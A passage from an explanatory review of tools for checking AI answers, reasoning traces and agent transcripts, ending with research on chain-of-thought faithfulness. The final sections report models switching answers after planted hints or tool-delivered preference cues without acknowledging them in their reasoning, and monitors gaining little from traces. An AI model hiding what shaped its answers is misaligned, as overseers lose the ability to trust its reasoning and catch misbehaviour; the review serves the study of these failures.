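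Kambhamettu and colleagues then asked twenty people questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors. People answered 70 percent correctly with the links and 12.5 percent without, and took 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. Their confidence hardly differed, so without the links they were usually wrong and seldom aware of it. On summaries that experts had verified, they scored 90 percent with the links and 75 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers designed the questions about the flawed summaries so that nobody could answer them without noticing a disagreement between the summary and the note, and a patient reading at home has no such prompt. Each condition also had only 40 answers, two from each person.

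In Attribution Gradients, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues object that readers can't learn anything about the evidence from a citation number, so they let readers explore it in steps. A reader clicks a cited sentence in an answer about scientific papers and sees its claims. Choosing a claim displays bars showing how many excerpts support it and how many contradict it. The reader can then read the excerpts, open one in the original PDF and see a short generated explanation of how it relates to the claim.

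The bars also separate sources that report their own findings from sources that cite somebody else's. For the Hubble claim, a magazine article that gave the launch date and credited NASA would be second-hand evidence. The reader can often expand a second-hand excerpt to see passages from the work it cites, in this case NASA's own page. The researchers obtained 74.5 percent of these cited works, some by looking them up manually. In their preliminary check, the software was largely accurate at telling support from contradiction but less reliable at telling first-hand from second-hand evidence.

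The software looks for evidence on each claim in every source the answer cites, because Kambhamettu and colleagues often found useful evidence in sources cited for other sentences. This can reveal disagreement among the sources, but the software never searches beyond them, so it can't correct a one-sided selection. The counts of supporting and opposing excerpts can also mislead, because the model, GPT-5.1, is instructed to leave out ambiguous or weak evidence. A reader who sees six supporting excerpts and none against may conclude that the question is settled, even if the papers also contained a dozen inconclusive results.

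Fifteen students, most of them in doctoral or medical programmes, spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for a claim and then rewrote the claim from memory. A grader who didn't know which interface they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 with Attribution Gradients and 2.87 with a chatbot that had the same papers loaded. Participants also remembered more of the evidence with Attribution Gradients, but Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that this test favoured their design, because they picked the test items from its list of excerpts. The study tested all the features together, so it can't show which of them helped.

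### What is at the other end

A link to one page leaves the reader dependent on that page. FACTS & EVIDENCE, the interface by Boonsanong and colleagues, searches the web and links each claim to several pages, each with its own verdict, a model-written reason and a label such as "news", "blog" or "government website". A reader who is checking medical advice can exclude all blogs and watch the scores change. The score for a sentence is

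credibility = pieces of evidence that support its claims ÷ all pieces of evidence

and the interface colours the sentence red below 0.3, orange from 0.3 and green from 0.6.

The colours can mislead. With three accurate pages for each claim, the Hubble sentence has nine pieces of evidence, and only the three for the claim about NASA support it. The score is 3/9, or 0.33, so the sentence is orange, for medium credibility, even though two of its three claims are false. If the sentence gave the correct figure of 35 years but kept the false launch date, the score would rise to 6/9, or 0.67, and the sentence would turn green. A reader has to open the individual claims to find the error. Every page also has equal weight, so several sites that copied the same wrong date could outweigh NASA.

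The quality of the search strongly affects error detection. Boonsanong and colleagues measured how well the system identified sentences with errors in ChatGPT's answers. Its F-score was 0.46 when it used keyword search to find relevant passages and 0.84 when it used the best embedding model.

TripleCheck compares each claim with two kinds of evidence: the passages that the answering system retrieved and a knowledge graph built from sources such as research papers, patents and clinical trials. For this comparison, it rewrites claims as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "vitamin B12 deficiency, increases, homocysteine levels". A triple can have support from both the graph and the passages, only one of them or neither. Separate flags mark contradictions.

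Support from the graph alone suggests that a claim may be true even though the answer's sources don't show it. For example, SciFact, a set of scientific claims for testing such systems, labels the vitamin B12 claim as unsupported by the accompanying text, but González and colleagues found good support for it in the graph. About 10 percent of SciFact's unsupported or contradicted claims were supported by the graph alone. A checker with only one label for failure would have given these claims the same label as invented ones.

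TripleCheck's F-score on SciFact was 0.70, lower than two of the four other systems González and colleagues tested under similar conditions, which scored 0.74 and 0.79. The only evidence from users is a review of 30 examples by one biomedical researcher, who liked the separate verdicts and regarded the graph as the more objective source. That confidence may be excessive, because software extracted the graph's relationships from text automatically and could have made the same kinds of mistake as the model that wrote the answer. Triples can also distort a claim. One SciFact claim is that one protein represses another in response to a signal. TripleCheck turns this into two triples, in which the first protein inhibits the second and the signal "induces" the first, so they no longer show that the repression is a response to the signal.

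Some claims have no reliable source to link to. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024) links claims to other answers by the same model. It puts the same question to the model several times, turns each claim in the main answer into a question such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?", and looks for the reply in every other answer. Small bars over the text show how many answers agree. People find it hard to compare answers by hand, and one participant in an early study said they would inspect only three even if ten were available.

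Agreement between answers shows that the model is consistent but doesn't prove that it is right. One RELIC participant, reading about Don Featherstone, saw that the answers gave different birth years and chose 1936 because more than half of them gave it. That was a reasonable guess, but a model that had learned a wrong date from a widely copied page might repeat it every time, and the bars would show full agreement. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that at least one of the answers is wrong.

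Doctors reading a summary of a long medical record have little time to compare sources. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) link every sentence of the summary to a single sentence in the original notes. Clicking a summary sentence opens the note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. This is fast, but the linked sentence can support a claim that is out of date. For example, a summary might say that a patient takes a drug and link to the note in which her doctor prescribed it, while a later note records that she stopped.

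In the evaluation, clinicians used the interface with invented patient records in 46 sessions and gave it an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Parambath and colleagues suggest that the design may make answers easier to verify, but the usability score doesn't measure whether the clinicians noticed errors.

A system can also use evidence to correct its own answer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers a medical question, splits the answer into claims and checks each one against seven passages from clinical guidelines. It rewrites the claims that fail and checks them again, up to three times, then rewrites the whole answer to include the corrections. The reader receives a corrected claim and the guideline passage that supports it.

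Experts compared the answers before and after. On 40 real cases from a hospital's tumour board, where specialists discuss treatment, half the answers improved and 7.5 percent got worse. On three sets of simpler questions, between 8 and 20 percent improved. With one model, MedGemma 27B, the loop detected 80 percent of hallucinations on the questions that the researchers had used to tune the system, and this is the figure in the abstract. The main version, which ran on GPT-4o, detected 50, 38 and 25 percent on the three sets of cancer questions. Hallucinations made up only 1 or 2 percent of the claims, so all of these detection rates depend on a handful of hallucinations.

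Dividing an answer into claims wasn't always the best way to improve it. When Vladika and colleagues had GPT-4o criticise and revise its own answer, its score on a test of medical guidelines rose by 2.9 points, compared with 1.1 points for the loop. Some smaller models gained more from the loop. But self-criticism doesn't provide a source for each claim. In a separate test of the links between claims and sources, GPT-4o ranked the correct guideline passage first in 75 percent of cases and in the top three in 92 percent. A reader who wants to judge the original model also needs to see the rejected claims, because the corrected answer doesn't show how often the model was wrong.

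### Why "supported" is too coarse

Most of these interfaces tell the reader whether a passage supports a claim, and some add whether it contradicts the claim or comes second-hand. None of them labels how the model got from the passage to the claim. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that readers need this information because some kinds of support deserve much more scrutiny than others. They give the example of a report by a fictional company, Acme, which includes the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". All the answers below could count as supported:

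| Support relation | Answer | What the reader has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "Total revenue reached $847.2 million" | Whether the words are in the report and mean the same in context |
| Paraphrase | "Revenue in Q2 2025 was US$ 847.2 million" | Whether "revenue" means total revenue to the person asking |
| Inference | Acme is doing well. | What counts as doing well, and whether other figures in the report point the other way |

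The Hubble example shows that the relation depends on the source as well as the claim. The NASA article gives 35 years in orbit, so an answer with that figure would be a paraphrase. If the only source were a page with the launch date, the same answer would be an inference, because it would require subtracting dates and assuming that the telescope had stayed in orbit. A reader who saw only the label "supported" would not see that assumption.

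Sarkar and colleagues worry that the word "supported" may stop readers from asking how a source supports a claim. They propose a taxonomy of support relations that might include direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and support that requires an extra assumption. They would start with a long list from linguistics and philosophy, then merge categories until trained annotators could reliably tell them apart and readers could use them. Next, they would label existing collections of claims and sources and test whether language models could assign the same labels.

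The taxonomy is a workshop proposal that nobody has yet built or tested. Sarkar and colleagues point out that almost any inference depends on something unstated. Even the step from "The cat sat on the mat" to "An animal sat on the mat" assumes that a cat is an animal. If every such assumption created a new category, there would be too many for annotators or readers to use. Many answers also draw on several passages, which may conflict, and the researchers leave open whether a label should describe one passage or the whole set.

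A reader with five minutes could still use a small set of labels, such as "quotation", "paraphrase" and "inference", to decide which links to open first. The labels would not be equally reliable, because software can confirm a quotation by comparing the words, but telling a fair paraphrase from an inference takes judgement. If a model labels an inference as a paraphrase, the reader is likely to skip the link that most needed checking.

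## How is a reasoning trace turned into steps, trees and graphs?

A reader can check each claim separately against a source, but a step in a reasoning trace also has to follow from earlier steps. An interface for traces therefore has to identify where each step begins and how the steps connect. For a short school arithmetic problem, this takes little more than labels. In a trace of a hundred sentences with false starts and corrections, it is seldom explicit which earlier sentence a step uses, so software has to reconstruct the connections.

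### One solution in three formats

Zhou and colleagues designed their interfaces for solutions of four to seven steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first rewrites each problem and its solution with labels that separate facts, steps in words, formulas, calculations and variables. One of the problems asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Part of its labelled content could look like this:

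| Label | Content |
|---|---|
| Fact | The bathroom is 10 tiles wide, and each tile is 6 inches long. |
| Step | Find the width of the bathroom in feet. |
| Formula | width = number of tiles × tile length ÷ 12 |
| Calculation | 10 × 6 ÷ 12 = 5 |
| Variable | width = 5 feet |
| Output | 50 square feet |

Another label marks the step with the planted mistake, so that the same mistake appears in every format.

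A second language model call combines the labelled content with a fixed template to produce a web page. The template for iCoT (interactive chain of thought) keeps the sentences but displays them one at a time, with forward and back buttons. iPoT (interactive program of thought) turns each step into a line resembling code, such as "width = 10 * 6 / 12", and a panel tracks each variable's value. iGraph draws quantities as nodes and operations as lines between them, running from left to right, with supporting text underneath. All three show the problem and a summary of its quantities in a panel on the left, and each variable has the same colour wherever it appears.

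Zhou and colleagues use the templates to keep the wording and layout consistent, so that differences between readers' results come from the format. The templates can't fully guarantee this, because a language model also writes the finished page and could change a number.

The controls change only which step is shown. A reader who spots a wrong number can report it but can't correct it and see the later values update, even in iPoT, which looks like a program that would allow this.

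The design also suits problems that contain all the numbers needed to solve them. If a step uses an eight-inch tile, the reader can look left and see that the problem gives six inches. For the Hubble question, the left panel would contain only the year 2025. iGraph would draw 1992 as an ordinary node leading into the subtraction, and the reader would have nothing on the screen to compare it with.

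### Reasoning that the reader can edit

When a question has no single correct answer, a reader is more likely to disagree with an assumption than to find a mistake in a calculation. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, an interface for such questions. DeepSeek-R1 first writes a trace. If the question is where to go for spring break, the trace might cover different types of traveller, then beaches, then Cancun and Miami, and then somewhere quieter. GPT-4o sorts the text into topics and subtopics, ignoring the original paragraphs because one topic often spans several of them. Hippo then draws the topics as a tree, one node at a time.

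While the tree is growing, the reader can pause it, edit, delete or regenerate a node, delete a whole branch, or write a prompt that adds a new one. Hippo also stops at nodes that GPT-4o flags as ones where the reader's input would help, such as a question about the traveller's budget. An early prototype stopped at every node, which took too much of the reader's attention. The current version also skips a question if its embedding similarity to a question already asked is above 0.8. When the reader has finished, Hippo replaces the original trace with the edited text, and the model generates a new answer from it.

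The lines in Hippo's tree connect a topic to its subtopics and don't show which statements depend on which. In the Hubble trace, the launch date and the subtraction could end up on neighbouring branches. If a reader corrected 1992 to 1990 on one branch, the other would still contain "2025 − 1992 = 33", and the new answer would depend on how the model handled the contradiction.

Hippo also highlights the matching nodes in the tree when a reader points at a sentence in the answer. GPT-4o finds these matches by comparing meanings, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't show that the node caused the sentence.

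*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) instead has the model write its reasoning in separate parts from the start. The parts come from the Paul–Elder critical thinking framework, which divides reasoning into elements such as purpose, assumptions, points of view, inferences and implications. The model writes these elements in order, and the user can correct each one before the model writes the next.

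In one example, a computer science student choosing a career uploads a 290-page report on the job market. Criticality first writes out his goal, and he makes it more specific. It then lists the assumptions behind its reasoning, with a bar beside each showing how many passages in the report support or contradict it. Assumptions that the report contradicts or doesn't support enough start switched off, and only those switched on affect the later elements. One assumption, about how quickly people can master technical skills, is off because a chart weakly contradicts it. The student opens the chart, decides that his own situation is different and switches the assumption on.

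This default makes sense for assumptions about the job market. But a report on employers contains no evidence about a particular student's savings or family, so assumptions about those could start switched off even if they were true. The student would have to notice and turn them on himself.

Criticality then compares the possible careers in a table. The user gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 10, and the system computes

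score of an option = sum of (weight of each criterion × the option's score on that criterion)

Suppose machine learning scores 8 for pay and 3 for how quickly the student could learn it, and web development scores 6 and 7. If both criteria are weighted 5, web development comes out ahead, 65 to 55. If pay is weighted 8 and speed 2, machine learning comes out ahead, 70 to 62. Moving the sliders shows the student that the recommendation depends on how much he cares about pay, which he might not learn from a paragraph recommending one career.

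The scores in the cells deserve more caution than the arithmetic. Each one combines the user's preferences, the balance of evidence in the report and an automatic assessment of the reasoning. The assessment covers nine standards, such as clarity, logic and fairness, and also appears as coloured icons on each element. Clicking a red icon's "auto-fix" button produces a rewritten version for the user to accept or reject. If the icon then turns green, the revision has passed only an assessment by the system that wrote it.

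### From sentences to a premise graph

Long traces need more automation. ReasonDiag, a system by Chen and colleagues, reconstructs their structure in several stages. It first makes every sentence a step, which is simple and consistent but gives a routine subtraction as much space as the idea that solves the problem. Chen and colleagues plan to merge simple operations.

GPT-5 then labels each step with its role in the reasoning: setting up the problem, planning, recalling a fact, computing, expressing uncertainty, gathering results, checking earlier work or giving the final answer. Readers can filter the display by these labels. GPT-5 also classifies each step by whether it contains something checkable.

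Next, for each checkable step, GPT-5 receives the question and all the reasoning so far, and identifies the step's premises, which are the earlier steps it directly relies on. Chen and colleagues took this method from the PARC system, whose developers found that language models identified 90 percent of premises. At that rate, if the misses were independent, all the links in a five-link path would be found only about 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). A missing link can make a step look unaffected by an error it inherits, unless repetition in the trace happens to provide another route to the same premise.

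ReasonDiag then checks the steps in two ways. For facts, it uses Loki, an open-source tool that breaks a step into small queries, searches the web and sorts the results into supporting, refuting and irrelevant evidence. If the sources conflict or Loki finds none, ReasonDiag flags the step as an error and leaves the reader to judge. It can therefore flag a true statement about an obscure subject as an error.

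For logic, it uses Z3, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true together. GPT-5 translates a step and its premises into formulas, and then into code that Z3 can run. With L for the launch year and Y for the number of years that have passed, the Hubble calculation becomes:

- Premises: L = 1992 and Y = 2025 − L
- Conclusion: Y = 33

The usual way to test whether a conclusion follows from the premises is to add its opposite, here Y ≠ 33, and have Z3 search for values that satisfy both. None exist, so the step is valid. If the trace had concluded that Y = 35, adding Y ≠ 35 would give L = 1992 and Y = 33, a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If the trace had never given a launch year, Z3 would find many such cases, including L = 2000 and Y = 25.

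Chen and colleagues' description of the test is hard to follow. They write that any small leap or unstated assumption produces an "unsatisfiable" result, meaning that no values fit, but in the usual test that result means the step is valid. A simpler test, which adds the conclusion itself to the premises, would detect contradictions but miss many leaps, because removing a premise makes it easier to find values that fit. Chen and colleagues clearly intend to flag any step that its stated premises don't fully justify. This will also flag sound steps that leave out something obvious, and a mistake in GPT-5's translation could produce a wrong verdict in either direction.

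### The Hubble error in the graph

The earlier Hubble trace, with its question and a planning step added, would go through the stages like this:

| No. | Sentence | Function | Premises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | How many years have passed between the launch of Hubble and 2025? | The question | – | – |
| 1 | I need the launch year first. | Planning | – | Nothing to check |
| 2 | Hubble was launched in 1992. | Recalling a fact | None | Refuted by web sources |
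| 3 | 2025 − 1992 = 33. | Computing | 0 and 2 | Valid, but depends on 2 |
| 4 | So 33 years have passed. | Final answer | 0 and 3 | Valid, but depends on 2 through 3 |

Sentence 2 appears as a red circle, and sentences 3 and 4 as green circles with red outlines. Pointing at the answer highlights the steps it depends on, and red lines mark the path from the false date. Clicking sentence 2 opens the evidence for and against it. Chen and colleagues call this structure a premise tree, but "graph" is more accurate because one step can be a premise of several others. In this example, the question is a premise of both the subtraction and the answer.

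If Loki also searched for the last sentence, it would find that 35 years had passed and mark the answer itself red. The reader would then see two red circles, and the line between them would show which one to examine first. The reader would still have to correct the reasoning, since ReasonDiag doesn't rewrite steps. Some people who tried it complained about this.

On a long trace, the reader starts with an overview that places all the steps along a horizontal line. Red arcs run forward from errors to the steps they affect, and grey arcs run back from expressions of doubt to the steps they concern. A filter can show only the most important steps, measured by how many other steps depend on them or by how much they contribute to the answer. Below the overview, GPT-5 groups the steps into sections with short summaries, and selecting a step scrolls the original text to it. When one step supports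 many others, the lines overlap, and one participant said it became impossible to tell which steps they joined.

Following the connections between steps can also reveal problems that no single sentence contains. One trace in Chen and colleagues' interviews was for a question about the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977. DeepSeek-R1 produced some statistics from memory and marked them as uncertain. Later steps repeated the figures without that caveat, though the model had found no new evidence. A doctoral student noticed the change as he followed the premises from step to step. He also found a branch about another player, Roy White, that had no line to the answer in the graph. The model had collected facts about White but never compared him with the other players.

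ReasonDiag can also work, in less detail, on the summaries that ChatGPT and Claude display in place of their full traces. The reader is then checking only the summary, so if it leaves out a faulty step, the graph has no circle for that step.

### How often the flags are right

Chen and colleagues tested the error detection on thirteen traces from DeltaBench, a collection of reasoning with labelled errors. DeltaBench labels whole sections, so ten people, nine of them at doctoral level, labelled individual sentences, covering the 1,171 out of 2,030 that were checkable. One of the ten was an author, and an author settled the remaining disagreements. The labels include errors that the model later corrected, so a flagged sentence can be a real error even when the final answer is correct.

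For error detection, precision is the share of flagged steps that are really wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the system flags. All three methods in the test used GPT-5:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| Simple prompt asking whether each sentence is wrong | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |
| DeltaBench's prompt, adapted to sentences | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.044 |

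The last row is not very informative, because DeltaBench's developers wrote that prompt for whole sections. The simple prompt is a more useful comparison. It found fewer of the errors but raised fewer false alarms.

The F1 column looks wrong at first. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

With 0.306 and 0.801, this gives 0.443, well above the printed 0.386. The reason is the order of the calculation. Chen and colleagues computed all three measures for each trace and then averaged each measure over the thirteen traces. Two of the traces show the effect:

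| Trace | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Average of the two rows | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

Applying the F1 formula to the averages of 0.40 and 0.85 would give 0.54, because after averaging, perfect recall on one trace would partly make up for poor precision on the same trace. Recomputing F1 from the published figures for all thirteen traces gives an average of 0.387 for ReasonDiag and 0.469 for the simple prompt, which match the printed values apart from rounding.

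The simple prompt has the higher F1 by either method, so the case for ReasonDiag's detector depends on its recall. The detector's recall was higher than the simple prompt's on seven traces, the same on three and lower on three. A paired t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.1, so the difference in recall could be due to chance.

An average precision of 0.306 suggests that about seven in ten flags are false alarms. For a reader working through all thirteen traces, the counts implied by the published rates give a higher share, roughly eight in ten, because the average counts every trace equally and the traces with the lowest precision had the most flags. For each false alarm, the reader has to open the flag, read the search results or the premises, and decide that the step was fine.

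Chen and colleagues prefer recall because they think missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. When the system misses an error, readers who suspect one have to search the whole trace, and those who don't will misunderstand the reasoning. A false alarm only adds an item to a short list. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier research by Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett as evidence that users prefer systems that miss fewer errors.

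The argument works only if the list of flags is short, and sometimes it was long. On trace 2, ReasonDiag found all ten errors, but the published rates imply that it flagged about 120 to 130 of the 150 checkable sentences to do so. At half a minute per flag, checking them all would take about an hour, and reading the trace from the top might be quicker. A reader who has dismissed thirty false alarms in a row may also dismiss the next flag without checking it.

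Many false alarms share a cause, which makes them quicker to clear. Chen and colleagues found that 44.48 percent of them came from errors passed along the graph. In trace 2, the fact-checker, Loki, rejected the true statement that any sum of consecutive whole numbers is a difference of two triangular numbers. Triangular numbers are the totals 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on that come from adding up the whole numbers from 1. For example, 4 + 5 + 6 is the sum of the numbers up to 6 minus the sum up to 3, or 21 − 6 = 15. Loki had retrieved a similar claim with a different meaning and treated it as a refutation, which led to flags on 18 consecutive steps.

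A reader who traces those eighteen flags back to one statement can dismiss them together, but only if they know enough mathematics to see that the statement is true despite the evidence on the screen. The other 55 percent of false alarms don't come from propagation, so the reader has to check them separately. Chen and colleagues suggest that future versions require their pipeline and a simple prompt to agree, which should remove some false alarms but could also lose some errors that only one method finds.

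### Records of what an agent did

An agent uses a language model over many turns to carry out a task, with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its record consists of messages, actions and the results the tools returned. A reader can check the agent's messages against these results, which a reasoning trace lacks. If an agent looked up when Hubble was launched, the record might contain its search, a page giving the date as April 24, 1990, and a later message in which the agent wrote 1992. The reader could compare the message with the page and see that the agent had miscopied the date.

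A record can also be far longer than a trace. According to *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a single record can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Developers often have many records, because they run the same agent on many tasks and repeat the runs after each change.

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool that helps a developer follow and change a run by a team of agents. It lists the messages the agents send one another and provides an overview for navigating long histories. The developer can pause the run, step through it one message at a time, and send a new message to one agent or to all of them. They can also return to an earlier point, edit a message and let the agents continue from there. In the Hubble case, the developer could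 change 1992 to 1990 and see whether the agents' report came out right. Returning to an earlier point doesn't undo actions outside the conversation, such as an email an agent has already sent.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to conversations in which a model solves a puzzle over several turns. Its platform, VISTA, lets a researcher change any message and start a parallel session with the same model or another one. VISTA also uses a language model to draw a tree of how the reasoning steps depend on each other. In one example, a model trying to deduce a three-digit code ignores the result of a test it has just made. Zhang and colleagues write that if the researcher edits the conversation and the new session avoids the mistake, this confirms the cause. One session is weak evidence, because a model can give different answers to the same text. The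 researcher would need to run both versions several times and compare how often each fails.

Docent, by the research group Transluce, is designed for searching and comparing whole collections of runs. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) present it in *Introducing Docent* as a way to find broken tasks, faults in the software around a model and unexpected behaviour. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* illustrates the basic two-stage search with agents that try to open files that don't exist. A language model first reads each transcript separately and reports whether this happened, what the agent was looking for and why. A later step groups the reports by cause, so the developer can read a few runs from each group instead of all of them.

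A search for something vaguer, such as cheating, requires a definition. According to Transluce, Docent has tools for turning such a word into a detailed procedure that a model can apply to every run, and people can label individual runs with their own judgements. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes an assistant that can compare the scores of two versions of a model, find where the newer one got worse and read the failed runs to explain why. The assistant's report supports each claim with provenance links to runs that a developer can open, but a model chose those runs and wrote the explanation.

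*Transect* (2026), a newer tool for long runs, lets the user analyse one, several or all attempts at a task. It keeps an identifier with each result, so a developer can review an attempt separately or compare it with the others. It also removes duplicate records from the logs of OpenClaw, an agent program whose logs repeat earlier records each time they are exported. Otherwise, one action could look like several.

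*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) shows what researchers can do once every run has such labels. Its reliability and failure analysis covers 1,634 transcripts from 36 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. GPT-5, working through Docent, flagged behaviours such as an agent checking its work or correcting itself. The researchers then compared two success rates:

difference = P(success | the behaviour occurred) − P(success | it did not occur)

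If 20 of 40 runs with self-checking succeeded (50%) and 21 of 60 runs without it succeeded (35%), the difference would be 15 percentage points. This wouldn't show that checking caused the extra successes. Stronger models may both check their work more often and succeed more often for other reasons. Also, an agent can correct itself only after making a mistake, which is more likely on a hard task. A fairer comparison would use runs of the same model on the same task. A developer would still need to read some of the transcripts to see whether GPT-5 had flagged the right behaviour.

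## Does the displayed reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Checking whether an argument in a reasoning trace is correct does not show whether that argument produced the answer. The premise graph of the Hubble trace links the wrong answer, 33 years, to the false launch date, 1992. But suppose the user had added, "I think it's about 33 years." The model might have adopted that figure, chosen 1992 because it fit, and then written the same steps, which would produce the same graph.

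A reader who only wants the right number doesn't need to know why the model got the launch date wrong, because NASA's article corrects it either way. But the cause matters to a developer, because giving the model a table of launch dates would help if it had misremembered the year but might do nothing if it tends to agree with its users.

Checking whether the steps are true and follow from each other tests the trace's soundness. A premise graph gives almost no evidence about the trace's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what determined the answer. In ReasonDiag, GPT-5 infers the links from the text, and Chen and colleagues never rerun the model that wrote the trace to see whether a step affected the answer.

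### Planting a hint

Nobody has a list of the real causes of a model's answer to compare with its trace. Researchers get around this by adding a cause of their own. One influential test of this kind comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and others that has no connection with ReasonDiag. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, adapted it for a larger set of models:

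1. The model answers a multiple-choice question from a standard test of academic knowledge.
2. It answers the same question again, this time with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If it switches to that option, the researcher concludes that the hint influenced it.
4. A classifier decides whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The score covers only the answers that switched:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

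According to Young, the 2025 paper found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful traces also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long, detailed trace doesn't guarantee that the model disclosed what influenced it.

Young found much higher rates of acknowledgement. Twelve open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run, answered 498 questions, and the five hints that consist of added text produced 10,276 switches. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 69.7 percent of them. Rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost double the earlier figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit this time, that the model itself may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition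 of acknowledgement. The higher figure is therefore poor evidence that traces have become more faithful.

The definition of an acknowledgement matters a great deal. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave a rate of 74.4 percent. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the traces without such phrases raised it to 82.6 percent. The panel version and Sonnet differ most on hints that apply social pressure:

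| What the hint claims | Phrase search and panel | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours this option. | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation. | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question gives this option as the answer. | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this option. | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access. | 88.4% | 79.4% |

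The phrase search counts any mention of the hint, while Sonnet had to judge whether the trace depends on it. Suppose a trace notes that a professor favours C, sets this aside and then builds a chemical argument for C, an answer the model had rejected before it was given the hint. The search would count the trace as faithful. Sonnet would probably classify it as unfaithful, which seems the better verdict, because a reader would think the chemistry had determined the answer. Of the 2,034 switches that followed the professor hint, 883 were counted as faithful by the phrase search but not by Sonnet, and only 2 by Sonnet but not by the search. Young didn't have people label the traces, so there is no independent standard for judging either classifier. The choice of classifier also changes the ranking of the models, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one and seventh under the other.

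Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. Young ran each version of a question only once, and a small change to a prompt can change a model's answer. A sixth hint, which only moved the target option to the top of the list, was followed by 186 switches, while the claim about an earlier conversation was followed by 650. If 186 of those 650 switches happened by chance, then the hint had no influence to acknowledge in more than a quarter of the cases behind the lowest figure in the table.

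In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young describes this as suppression, though an answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to explain how the model reached it. Either way, an interface that divides only the answer into claims would rarely include one about the hint.

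Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports tests for it on standard benchmarks. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as whether A is older than B and whether B is older than A, and supports it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not completely faithful.

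### Preferences that arrive through a tool

Hint tests usually put the hint in the user's message, but the emails, files and search results an agent reads could also influence its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on topics such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's preference. This evidence appeared in identical wording either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

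A trace passed only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Mentioning the preference wasn't enough. Gema and colleagues then calculated how often a model tailored its answer without saying so in the trace:

unstated tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers whose trace states the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 40 percent of their traces state the decision, the other 60 percent don't, so the rate is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent of all answers.

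All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool or when they had to infer it. Unstated tailoring was between 3 and 21 percentage points more common with tool results than with user messages. Gema and colleagues then instructed the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. With this instruction, the gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unstated tailoring became more common with user messages.

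Reading the trace also gave a monitor little help. GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts from eight of the models and scored how far each answer had been adapted to a preference. With the trace included, it scored a tailored transcript above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. The trace added only 1 to 2 percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the preference came from a tool. An older monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the traces but did worse or no better overall.

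An answer can match a preference by coincidence, especially when there are only two sides. To limit this, Gema and colleagues calculated their rates only from questions on which the model took no firm side when given no information about the user. They wrote the tool calls themselves, so the models never chose to read the emails. Language models did the judging, and with a second judge the rates of stated decisions were higher but the main pattern was the same.

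If a model took its direction from an email and never wrote this down, the interface has no step or link that would let a reader check the email's influence. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a trace can still help a monitor catch misbehaviour, even if it leaves out some of what the model computed. This benefit may not last, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

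### Running the model again without a sentence

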